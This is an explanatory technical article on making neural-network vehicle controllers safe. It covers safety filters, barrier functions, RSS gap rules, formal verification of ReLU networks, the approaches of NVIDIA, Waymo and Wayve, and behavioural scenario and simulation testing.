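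Conditions can conflict. If avoiding the obstacle requires a command of −2.47 or less, and another rule forbids braking harder than −2 because a lorry is close behind, no command satisfies both and the optimisation problem has no solution. Wong and colleagues apply the projections in order of rank, with the most important last so that it overrides the others. Here the obstacle condition ranks higher, so the car brakes at 2.47. Wong and colleagues' guarantee requires that, when two conditions have equal rank, satisfying one never breaks the other. They concede that their camera-based driving task may not meet this requirement and treat its safety results as empirical.

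### Barrier functions

Plain projection sends the least cautious command permitted. The example car has a margin of 60 − 57.14 = 2.86 m, and braking at 2.47 uses all of it in half a second. Every later command must be full braking, and the car comes to rest touching the obstacle. The Simplex fallback stops the car 2.86 m short of the obstacle if it keeps control until the car is stationary.

A control barrier function limits how fast the margin can shrink. It is a function h(x) that is zero or more exactly in the states the designer wants to stay in. For the car, h = d − v²/(2b). Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, use the version for controllers that act in steps:

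h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − β) · h(x), with 0 < β < 1

Here x⁺ is the next state, and each step may use up at most a fraction β of the margin. At 60 m, β = 0.5 lowers the highest permitted acceleration to −2.98 m/s², and β = 0.1 lowers it to −3.40 m/s². Full braking leaves h unchanged, so it always satisfies the condition.

A small β also makes the filter act earlier. At 100 m, the plain stopping rule still permits acceleration of 2 m/s², while β = 0.1 requires braking at 1.96 m/s². Passengers may prefer the earlier braking, but the guarantee holds for any β, so someone still has to choose the value.

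The continuous-time version, which most of the literature uses, requires that h never fall faster than some function α(h), often ω times h. The choice of ω made a large difference in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a point moving towards a goal between three obstacles and measured how far the filtered commands were from the original, unsafe ones. The mean squared difference was 379 with ω = 10 and 1,095 with ω = 0.1. Both filters kept every safety condition, but the point reached the goal only with ω = 10.

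### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car in traffic also has to allow for what other drivers might do. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known part is the minimum distance behind another vehicle:

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B))

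The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during the response time ρ. It then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the gap is smaller than d_min, the rear car has to brake at b or more after the response time, until the gap is at least d_min again.

For a stationary obstacle, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and the example car's figures, d_min is 10 + 0.25 + 63 = 73.25 m. The braking table starts to restrict the car at the same distance, because both calculations allow for half a second of full acceleration. Behind a lorry that is also doing 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², d_min is 48.25 m, or 2.4 seconds of driving at that speed.

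RSS uses two speeds, a gap and four constants, so a checker takes a few lines of code and needs no forecast of the lorry driver's intentions. Further rules cover sideways gaps, right of way and limited visibility. The constants are hard to choose. Raising the rear car's guaranteed braking from 3.5 m/s² to 6 m/s² cuts the required gap behind the lorry from 48 m to 22 m. An optimistic constant can make the calculated gap too short to be safe, while a cautious one makes the car leave gaps that other drivers fill. Even a correct braking figure can become wrong as the tyres wear.

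### Invariant sets for more complicated machines

The set of states from which a car can stop has a one-line formula because the car's state has only two variables, speed and distance. For most machines, nobody knows such a formula. A conventional method divides the state space into a grid and calculates which cells belong to the set. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, but the ten variables that describe a drone's position, velocity and orientation give 10²⁰ cells.

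Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the grid by simulating a fallback, which they call the backup policy, while the machine is running. They start from a small base set around a steady state, such as level flight, in which a simple controller provably holds the machine for ever. A state x belongs to the invariant set if the backup policy gets from x to the base set within a time T without violating a safety condition on the way:

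C_T = { x : Φ(x, T) ∈ B and Φ(x, t) ∈ S for all t from 0 to T }

Here Φ(x, t) is the simulated state after t seconds of the backup policy, B is the base set and S is the set of states that satisfy the safety conditions. For the example car, B would be the states in which the car is stopped in front of the obstacle, and the backup policy would be to brake. In each control cycle, the software simulates the recovery and calculates how a small change in the current command would alter it. This gives linear conditions on the command, and a projection finds the nearest command that satisfies them.

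The backup policy can itself be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it. If it fails to recover from some state, the failure shows up in the simulation and that state is left out of the set. A poor backup policy therefore makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe. If the example car's backup policy braked at only 2 m/s², the filter would require 100 m of clear road at 20 m/s instead of 57 m.

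Training the backup policy can increase the number of states from which the vehicle can recover. Yun and colleagues use a reward of βᴺ for reaching the base set safely in N steps and nothing for failing, where β is a discount factor below 1, so faster recoveries receive a larger reward. In a simulated lane-keeping task, the vehicle could recover from 33 percent of states with the trained policy, compared with 23 percent with a conventional one. With a longer simulated horizon, the learned set covered 98 percent of the largest possible invariant set in the slice they compared, at 5 m/s. For a drone manoeuvre, the share of relevant states just below the ceiling from which the drone could recover rose from 35.5 to 69.3 percent.

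The guarantee depends on assumptions that are strong for a drone: the equations of motion are known exactly, there are no disturbances, and the control rate is fast enough to catch violations between steps.

### Projection inside the network

Projection can also be the network's last layer, so that training takes the correction into account. This requires computing how the corrected command changes when the raw one does.

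HardNet, by Min and Azizan, adds a correction term to the network's output so that the command satisfies a set of linear conditions. According to Zhao and colleagues, the method requires those conditions to be linearly independent. A command made of two numbers can have at most two linearly independent conditions, so a robot with speed limits and three obstacles has too many.

Their own constraint-affine network removes the restriction. When a command consists of two numbers, the permitted commands form a polygon, and the permitted point nearest to a forbidden one lies on an edge or at a corner. The layer calculates a candidate for every edge and corner, discards those that violate another condition, and keeps the nearest of the rest. In three dimensions, the polygon becomes a solid with faces, edges and corners, and the number of candidates grows quickly. The "Lite" version skips the edges,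 so it can miss the nearest point, but it always finds a permitted point if one exists.

Zhao and colleagues also make the filter's strictness learnable by multiplying α(h) by a factor that a second network calculates from the state. At the boundary h is zero, so the product is zero whatever the factor, and the learned part can change how early the filter acts but not where the boundary is. In the test with three obstacles, this reduced the mean squared difference to 226, compared with 379 for the filter with the well-chosen fixed ω, though the result varied a lot between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 95. HardNet broke the safety conditions in 2.97 percent of cases, slightly more often than an ordinary network trained with penalties, at 2.67 percent. The test had too many conditions for HardNet's guarantee to apply, so it is weak evidence of how HardNet performs on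 problems it suits.

Findeisen and colleagues wanted a layer that fits on a small processor and always finishes on time. An ordinary optimisation program may return a forbidden command if it has to stop early. Their layer works when the permitted commands form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. It starts at the centre, which is permitted, and moves towards the network's command in a fixed number of steps. A rule for the step size keeps every intermediate point inside the ellipse, so the program can stop after any step. On about 740 forbidden commands from a trained network, the layer's output was on average 1.4 m/s² from the exact projection after one step and 0.1 m/s² after ten.

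One test of state-dependent limits involved a simulated drone that flies through mazes using a laser scanner. A planner covers the route with overlapping cells, and the barrier condition for the current cell defines the ellipse of permitted accelerations. The controller is a small network trained on up to 83,000 commands from a model predictive controller that had access to the map.

### What the filter costs

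In the lane-keeping task, Yun and colleagues compared several filters with methods that only encourage safety during training. The task was to follow a curve that swings 2.5 m to either side of the centre while staying within 1.8 m of it, so the vehicle could not do both throughout. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 episodes with each trained controller.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical sideways error |
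|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations, no filter | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Penalty adjusted during training, no filter | 30.0% | 0.52 m |
| High penalty, no filter | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Filter with a precomputed barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m |
| Filter with a conventional backup policy | 100% | 0.97 m |
| Filter with a learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m |

Even a vehicle that followed the curve perfectly up to the limit and then stayed there would be off by about 0.35 m on this measure. The best filter adds less than 0.2 m to that, and the one with the precomputed barrier function adds 1.4 m. How much a filter reduces performance therefore depends mostly on how large an invariant set its designers can find.

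The high-penalty network also had no violations in 10,000 episodes, so its test results alone don't distinguish it from a filtered one. In the drone task, the same method had violations in about 0.1 percent of episodes, by at most 4 mm, while the filters had none. The filters' perfect scores are weak evidence about real vehicles because the simulator uses the same equations as the filter, and the theorem already predicts 100 percent compliance under those equations. The runs only measure the lost performance and reveal any programming errors.

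When Findeisen and colleagues added a gust of wind, which their equations omit, the drone sometimes left its cell even though every acceleration had satisfied the condition.

Their filter also corrected about two fifths of the network's commands, even when the network was trained on the full data. Most of these corrections probably prevented no collision, because networks trained on the full data never touched a wall in 108 flights through narrow mazes with the filter switched off. The ellipse leaves out many accelerations that would have been safe. The corrections were usually small, because a typical forbidden command lay only about 2 percent outside the ellipse.

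Frequent correction can also leave a machine stuck. In one maze, the filter brought the drone to rest before a bend. The scanner then returned the same reading at every step, the network produced the same command, and the filter reduced it to zero each time, so the drone stayed safe but never reached the goal. Before the network had learned anything, every unfiltered flight hit a wall, while the filtered flights all avoided the walls but failed to reach the goal.

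Training with the filter in the loop can reduce these losses. When Yun and colleagues added the filter to their drone controller only after training, it remained safe, but its tracking was 41 to 45 percent worse than with the filter in place from the start. The maze results are less clear. They show how many of 108 flights reached the goal with the filter active:

| Training examples | Trained with the filter | Filter added afterwards |
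|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 |
| Full data | 96 | 102 |

The 108 flights covered six mazes, six starting points and three training runs. Every count is a multiple of six, which suggests that all six starting points in a maze usually led to the same result. If so, the effective sample is closer to 18 than to 108. At that size, the advantage with 10,000 examples is fairly convincing (17 of 18 against 10 of 18, with a p-value of about 0.02 on Fisher's exact test), while the small disadvantages with more data could be due to chance.

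A network trained with a filter may also come to depend on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained drone controller, every episode contained a violation. Such a network does not behave safely if the filter fails, which weakens the case for treating the filter as a second line of defence. An engineer who wants two independent layers therefore has a reason to add the filter after training, even though the controller then tracks worse.

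Computing time is the smallest drawback of these limits. The controller and filter of Yun and colleagues take 0.34 ms per decision for lane keeping and up to 0.82 ms for the drone, on a data-centre graphics processor. The controller of Findeisen and colleagues takes 22 microseconds on a laptop processor, compared with 0.8 ms for the model predictive controller that its network imitates. They have also compiled an earlier version of the network, with its safety layer, for a common microcontroller, where it takes up about 36 KiB of program memory, but they have not yet flown it. The layer of Zhao and colleagues processed its test set in 11.3 seconds, compared with 13.6 for a conventional filter, so avoiding the optimisation program saved only about a sixth of the time. Autoware's controller sends a command every 30 ms, which leaves enough time to run any of these filters. None of these timings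 include working out where the obstacles are, which takes far longer than checking a command against them.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

Companies that build driverless cars describe similar designs in much less detail. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that NVIDIA's driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end AI system alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", with redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Soares describes the same pairing in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, for a car meant for future robotaxi services without human supervision.

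The arrangement resembles Simplex. At the CES trade show, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between the two stacks and hands control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when the system is "not very confident" (TechInformed, 2026).

Simplex, however, switches based on whether the fallback could still recover from the next state, rather than on confidence. A network could assign full confidence to an acceleration of +2 m/s² for the example car at 60 m, and an evaluator that checked only confidence would pass it. NVIDIA's evaluator may well check recoverability too, but Huang's description does not mention it.

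Other parts of the design are closer to a machine-checkable limit. NVIDIA describes the guardrails in its Halos safety software, among them automatic emergency braking and collision warning, as "deterministic, rule-based functions". A deterministic rule gives the same output for the same inputs, so engineers can test it and, in principle, prove properties of it. NVIDIA has not said in these descriptions what the rules are, how much braking they assume or how they treat uncertain measurements, so an outsider cannot tell whether the states the rules protect form a control-invariant set.

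### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis also have a check between the learned driver and the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes it as a separate on-board layer that monitors every trajectory the driver proposes. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer is supposed to act as "a hard backstop". Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to check plans against "hard physics-based constraints" and traffic laws.

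The layer could be both "AI-based" and "hard" if the two words refer to different parts of it. A learned component could estimate where the pedestrians are, and ordinary code could then test whether the trajectory hits them. A learned component could also determine what the car does after the code rejects a trajectory. In both cases the test is exact, but its result is only as good as the estimates it receives. If a network instead classifies trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable, there is no machine-checkable limit, and the same trajectory could be classified differently whenever Waymo retrains the network.

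Waymo's description fits all of these possibilities, but it does establish that the layer checks whole trajectories instead of steering and braking commands. The system also has the data an exact test would need. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, its driving model produces explicit lists of objects and road elements as well as the usual internal numbers, partly for safety validation while the car is driving. Ordinary code could easily check a trajectory against such a list, or test whether a turn needs more grip than the tyres have.

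It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the model it checks. According to the same post, a single foundation model predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's trajectories and produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, a cyclist the model overlooks could be missing from both the plan and the check. The layer may have its own information about the surroundings, but neither post mentions any. Waymo bases its public case for safety on its driving record, which cannot show how much the layer contributes because it covers the driver and the layer together.

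## The case for proving limits on the network before it is deployed

A safety filter has to work for as long as the vehicle is moving, and it needs a safe command to send whenever it rejects one. Supporters of network verification want to settle the matter before the vehicle goes into service. For the example car, they would try to prove:

*For every speed and distance from which the car can still stop, the network's output obeys the stopping rule.*

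If this is true, a filter that enforces the stopping rule would never have anything to correct, so the car can drive without one. The statement also covers every speed and distance in the region, including combinations no test engineer would think to try. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) adds that a proof suits systems with no obvious fallback, and that a failed proof is also useful because the software can list the inputs at which the network breaks the rule.

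### Bounding a network's outputs

Most of the networks that researchers verify consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Take a network with two inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two such neurons:

output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

Bound propagation pushes the input ranges through the network one operation at a time:

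1. x − y lies between −1 and 1, and so does y − x.
2. After the ReLU, each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum lies between 0 and 2.

This calculation is sound, meaning that no permitted input can produce an output outside the calculated range. But the range is loose, because the calculation doesn't account for one neuron always being zero when the other is positive. The output is the distance between x and y, which never exceeds 1. An engineer can use the bound of 2 to prove that the output stays below 2.5, but not that it stays below 1.5, even though it does.

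Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact range. If x is at least y, the second neuron is zero and the first is x − y, so their sum lies between 0 and 1. If y is larger, the first neuron is zero and the second is y − x, so the range is the same.

Proving limits is hard because the number of cases can double with every neuron that could be either positive or zero, so 300 such neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

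Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Instead of a plain number, the software can carry a straight-line formula in the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives:

output ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1

The x and y cancel, and the bound is exact without splitting. In larger networks, the straight lines usually make the bounds somewhat loose. The leading tools then split a neuron or an input range in two, recalculate the bounds for each half, and stop splitting a half once its bounds prove the property.

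### Collision avoidance for drones

Early work in this field focused on the small neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype of the system used 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network takes five inputs that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and it scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and four turns.

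Before 2017, specialised verification tools could handle only a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Their program represents each neuron by two variables, its value before and after the ReLU, and at first allows pairs of values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It corrects these pairs one at a time and splits a neuron into cases only when necessary, so it can skip most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations. They used it to prove, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course.

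Researchers still use these networks to compare tools. The standard set has 186 questions, each about whether one network has one property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each, and two of them took about two seconds on many of the questions. Faster hardware must account for some of the improvement. The property held for 139 questions, and for the other 47 the tools found an input that breaks it.

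### How large a network the tools can handle

VNN-COMP runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. The table lists some of its results, counting either a proof or a counterexample as an answer.

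| Network | Parameters | Inputs that one question covers | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller of a simulated drone, with a proof of stability | 275 | A band of states | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image with slight changes | 123 of 200 |
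| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | One image with slight changes | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | One image with slight changes | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 questions concern tiny changes to a single photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. With so little variation in the inputs, most neurons cannot switch between positive and zero, so little splitting is necessary. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, but no tool proved any property of them, and all 36 answers were counterexamples.

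A proof about a network with 138 million parameters therefore doesn't mean that the tools could verify a driving network of that size over all the situations it will meet. The questions that cover a large part of the state space, as the example car's would, are about the networks at the top of the table, which have a few thousand parameters.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this also has drawbacks. The competition included classifiers that sorted small photographs into ten categories and were trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value. One classifier labelled 83.5 percent of the test photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0 percent that the label was correct and would stay the same under every such change. A wider version labelled 85.4 percent correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3 percent, partly because the tool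 ran out of time on 14.3 percent of the photographs, up from 6.6 percent, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

The tools themselves make mistakes. α,β-CROWN received one penalty for a wrong answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, received 94. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, far more than the winner. Those proofs deserve some suspicion, because ACT received ten penalties on other questions and a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision-transformer questions, had removed most of those with easy counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it in two months.

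### From outputs to collisions

The ACAS Xu properties are open-loop, meaning that they relate the network's inputs to its outputs. Proving that a network advises a turn when an intruder is close does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, which depends on both the network and the physics over time.

The direct way to prove a closed-loop property is to start from a set of states, bound the commands the network might give, bound the states that could follow, and repeat. Any looseness in the bounds accumulates. Suppose a car is up to 1 m off its line in either direction, and the controller corrects half the error at each step, so the error halves each time. A calculation that ignores the link between the error and the correction adds a range of ±0.5 m to a range of ±1 m and gets ±1.5 m. After ten steps it gives ±58 m, although the true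 range is ±1 mm. Real tools track such links and do far better, but some looseness remains. Their guarantees typically cover seconds of operation, which is too short for a system such as cruise control that has to be safe on a trip of any length.

At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, presented a method without a time limit. Differential dynamic logic can describe a program and the physics it controls in one formula. For the example car, such a formula would be:

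d ≥ v²/7 → [(control; motion)\*] d ≥ 0

Here *control* chooses any acceleration that the stopping rule permits, and *motion* lets the car move according to its equations of motion for at most 0.5 seconds. The asterisk means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that what follows them is true after every possible run. In words, a car that starts with enough room to stop never hits the obstacle. The method has four steps:

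1. Engineers prove such a formula for a control envelope, which is a rule that permits certain commands in each state. The proof uses an invariant, which for the example car is again the set of states from which it can still stop.
2. Software turns the envelope into an arithmetic condition on the state and the command.
3. A verification tool searches the invariant for a state in which the network's command breaks the condition.
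4. If there is no such state, the network is one of the controllers that the proof in step 1 already covers, so the system is safe for any length of time.

Only step 3 involves the network, and it is an open-loop question. The hand-guided proof handles the physics and the unlimited time, using the same inductive argument as for a safety filter.

Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, but the usual verification tools accepted only linear conditions. A crude workaround is to divide the states into small boxes and set a constant limit in each. In the box covering speeds from 19 to 20 m/s and distances from 60 to 61 m, the worst case is 20 m/s at 60 m, so the network would have to brake at 2.47 m/s² or more throughout the box. But a car doing 19 m/s at 61 m needs to brake at only 0.03 m/s², so this limit would reject many safe networks.

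Teuber and colleagues instead approximate the curved boundary with straight lines and pass the resulting linear questions to an ordinary tool. If the tool finds a possible counterexample, their program checks it against the exact condition, which it can do because a ReLU network is linear within a small enough region. In principle, this always ends in a proof or a real counterexample. On a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, they proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios and listed every region of counterexamples in others. Their theory also covers networks with smooth activation functions, but their program handles only ReLU networks.

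Other tools have begun to catch up. In 2026, VNN-COMP introduced a format that can express nonlinear conditions, and three general-purpose tools each answered at least 49 of 50 questions about a cruise controller. For at least one question, α,β-CROWN reported a proof and Vibecheck reported a counterexample, and both got full marks. The rules allow this when the violation is small enough to be a rounding error.

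### A highway controller, filtered and verified

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a public challenge set for the 2025 ABZ conference, which was to make a neural network drive safely on a simulated motorway. Their proof concerns a single straight lane. The car in front may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. The car controlled by the network reacts at irregular intervals of at most T seconds and can rely on only part of its maximum braking power. The cars must always stay at least one car length apart.

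The resulting condition requires that if both cars brake, with the front car braking as hard as it can, they end up at least one car length apart. A separate case covers a car that stops before its next command. The example car's stopping rule lacks this case, so it can fail at very low speed. At 0.5 m/s and 5 cm from the obstacle, the rule permits braking at 2 m/s², but the car then needs 6.25 cm to stop. The error arises because the rule lets the car roll backwards after stopping. A person could easily miss this, but a proof checker such as KeYmaera X, which Prebet and colleagues used, would reject the proof for a car that can't reverse. Checking each of their proofs took less than two minutes.

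A monitor, a shield and a verification tool can all use the same condition. The monitor uses it to decide when to switch to a fallback, as in Simplex. The shield masks the actions the condition forbids and takes the most probable of the rest. The verification tool searches for states in which the network breaks the condition.

The first problem Prebet and colleagues found was in the simulator. In the written specification, the network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. But in the networks supplied with the challenge, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and speed up. They therefore trained their own network with real braking and accelerating commands.

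The first network performed flawlessly in the simulator's normal traffic, but verification showed that it was unsafe. A second, smaller network with two layers of 16 neurons was then trained in traffic where each of the other cars had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop at every step. Most training runs started from states in which a crash was avoidable.

| | First network | Second network |
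|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 test runs with a hard-braking car in front | 996 | 0 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions of counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, hard-braking car in front | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second column is the best evidence in this study for verification over testing. A network with no crashes in 1,000 difficult runs still had thousands of avoidable crashes in states that the runs had missed. The list of regions is also complete, so under the model's assumptions, the network obeys the condition in every state outside them.

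The counts don't measure how dangerous either network is, because the regions differ in size and a state in a region leads to a crash only if the other car behaves badly enough. The second network's larger crash counts don't mean that it is worse, because its verification covered up to four other cars instead of one. To keep that problem manageable, Prebet and colleagues assumed that each additional car was faster than the one behind it.

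The simulator also produced crashes that the proof ruled out. In 181 runs with normal traffic and 40 with hard braking, the second network's car crashed even when an emergency stop replaced the network's commands. The simulator calculates motion in coarse time steps. With finer steps, the car no longer crashed under the emergency stop, but in almost all of these runs it still crashed under the network's own commands.

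Neither network passed verification, so both would have needed a filter to drive. With the monitor or the shield, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a hard-braking car in front, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. Verification revealed what was wrong with the networks and produced examples the engineers could use in further training, but the first network was safe to use in the simulation only with a filter. Shrinking a network further would make verification easier, since the computation required grows exponentially with network size, but a smaller network may drive worse.

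### Networks that take camera images

The highway networks receive the positions and speeds of other cars as numbers, so any proof about these networks relies on the program that supplies those numbers. Many other driving networks take camera images directly. An engineer would like to prove that such a network makes the car brake whenever the image shows a pedestrian in the lane. To do this with a verification tool, the engineer would have to define which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition as a formula, which is why engineers use neural networks for recognition.

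Researchers instead verify properties that they can write down. The most common one is that small changes to the pixels of a given photograph don't change the network's answer. A proof of this property shows that the network tolerates slight noise in that photograph, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian in different clothes or at a different distance.

Another set of problems in the competition involves small camera movements and networks that recognise indoor objects. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements are only a few ten-thousandths of a degree or around a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 20 m/s travels in half a microsecond.

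The most promising workaround replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. For an aircraft moving along a taxiway, this generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces an image the camera might see. Researchers join the generator to the controller and verify the two as one network with four inputs, so an engineer can state the property in terms of the aircraft's position. Nine tools in the competition answered all 60 questions about this network, and for 59 of them they proved that the steering stays close to that of a simple linear controller.

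Such a proof covers every image that the generator can produce, but not conditions it was never trained to produce, such as a wet surface or low sun. Measuring how closely the generated images match real ones requires ordinary testing with a real camera.

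## The case for judging a controller by how it behaves

In behavioural testing, a tester can push a dummy pedestrian in front of a car and see whether the car stops, without needing a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. Such a test covers the whole system, from the camera to the tyres. Supporters of this approach argue that a safety claim should also be about the whole system, because that system determines whether the car hits someone.

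### The argument of the end-to-end developers

Wayve, a London company, builds an end-to-end driving system. Its engineers think hand-written safety rules make such a system less safe in unusual situations, because people can't write rules for events they haven't foreseen. In Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report, Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, says the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in these situations. He says human drivers stay safe because they become more cautious when they do not know what comes next.

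The example car's stopping rule holds only for a stationary obstacle and a road with enough grip to brake at 3.5 m/s². If there is ice on the road, or a mattress is sliding off the lorry ahead, the rule gives a wrong answer without any warning. Engineers can add rules only for hazards they have thought of. A network trained on a lot of driving may respond sensibly to a mattress even if nobody planned for one, and the way to find out is to test the network.

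Tesla has taken the same approach. In the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, Tesla announced that one neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. Tesla's system uses only cameras, while Wayve's works with many kinds of sensor.

Waymo also uses end-to-end learning, but told Reuters that such models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company with the longest driving record. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems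 to be quicker to develop but would not call either approach safer.

Nissan plans to put Wayve's system into a van in Japan by March 2028, although its technology chief finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". A customer in that position has to rely largely on how the vehicle behaves.

### Scenario tests

A scenario test puts the car in a defined situation and records what it does, as a driving examiner would. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed 14 such tests at the University of Michigan and describe them in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*.

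In one test scenario, another car cuts in front of the tested car. Each case is a combination of the distance between the cars and their relative speed when the other car starts to move over. The team took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and graded each combination by how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision. They left out combinations more difficult than any recorded driver had managed. Then they drew 36 cases, with more from the high-risk region, and ran each three times. The car failed the test if it collided even once.

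In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It never hit a car that cut in, but it hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of the cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk. A controller can also pass a test while driving poorly. Autoware overreacted to about four fifths of the cut-ins, which in real traffic would annoy passengers and surprise the driver behind.

The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on a track, where a dummy car and a dummy child moved on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6 percent of the time.

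### Simulating rare events

Scenario tests cover only situations that somebody has listed. To find others, testers let the controller drive whole trips in simulated traffic. The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive, but the recorded cars follow their old paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes early, the car behind does not react. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to the tested car. It simulates tens of billions of miles, far more than its staff could watch, so an automated critic searches the results for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving.

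Crashes are rare even in simulation if the traffic is realistic. Human drivers in Michigan have about three crashes per million miles, so an accurate simulation of them spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x on real roads and Q(x) its probability in the simulation. After N simulated situations, the estimated crash probability is:

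p ≈ (1/N) · Σ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), summed over the situations that ended in a crash

Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the controller crashes in a tenth of those encounters and in no others, so the true crash probability is 1 in 100,000. If the simulation makes the driver ahead brake hard half the time, 1,000 encounters produce about 50 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the true probability of hard braking divided by the simulated one, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 1 in 100,000. If the simulation kept the true braking rate, it would need about five million encounters to produce 50 crashes.

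But the estimate depends on P. If real drivers brake hard twice as often as the simulation's designers think, the true crash probability is twice the estimate, and running the simulation longer doesn't reveal the error.

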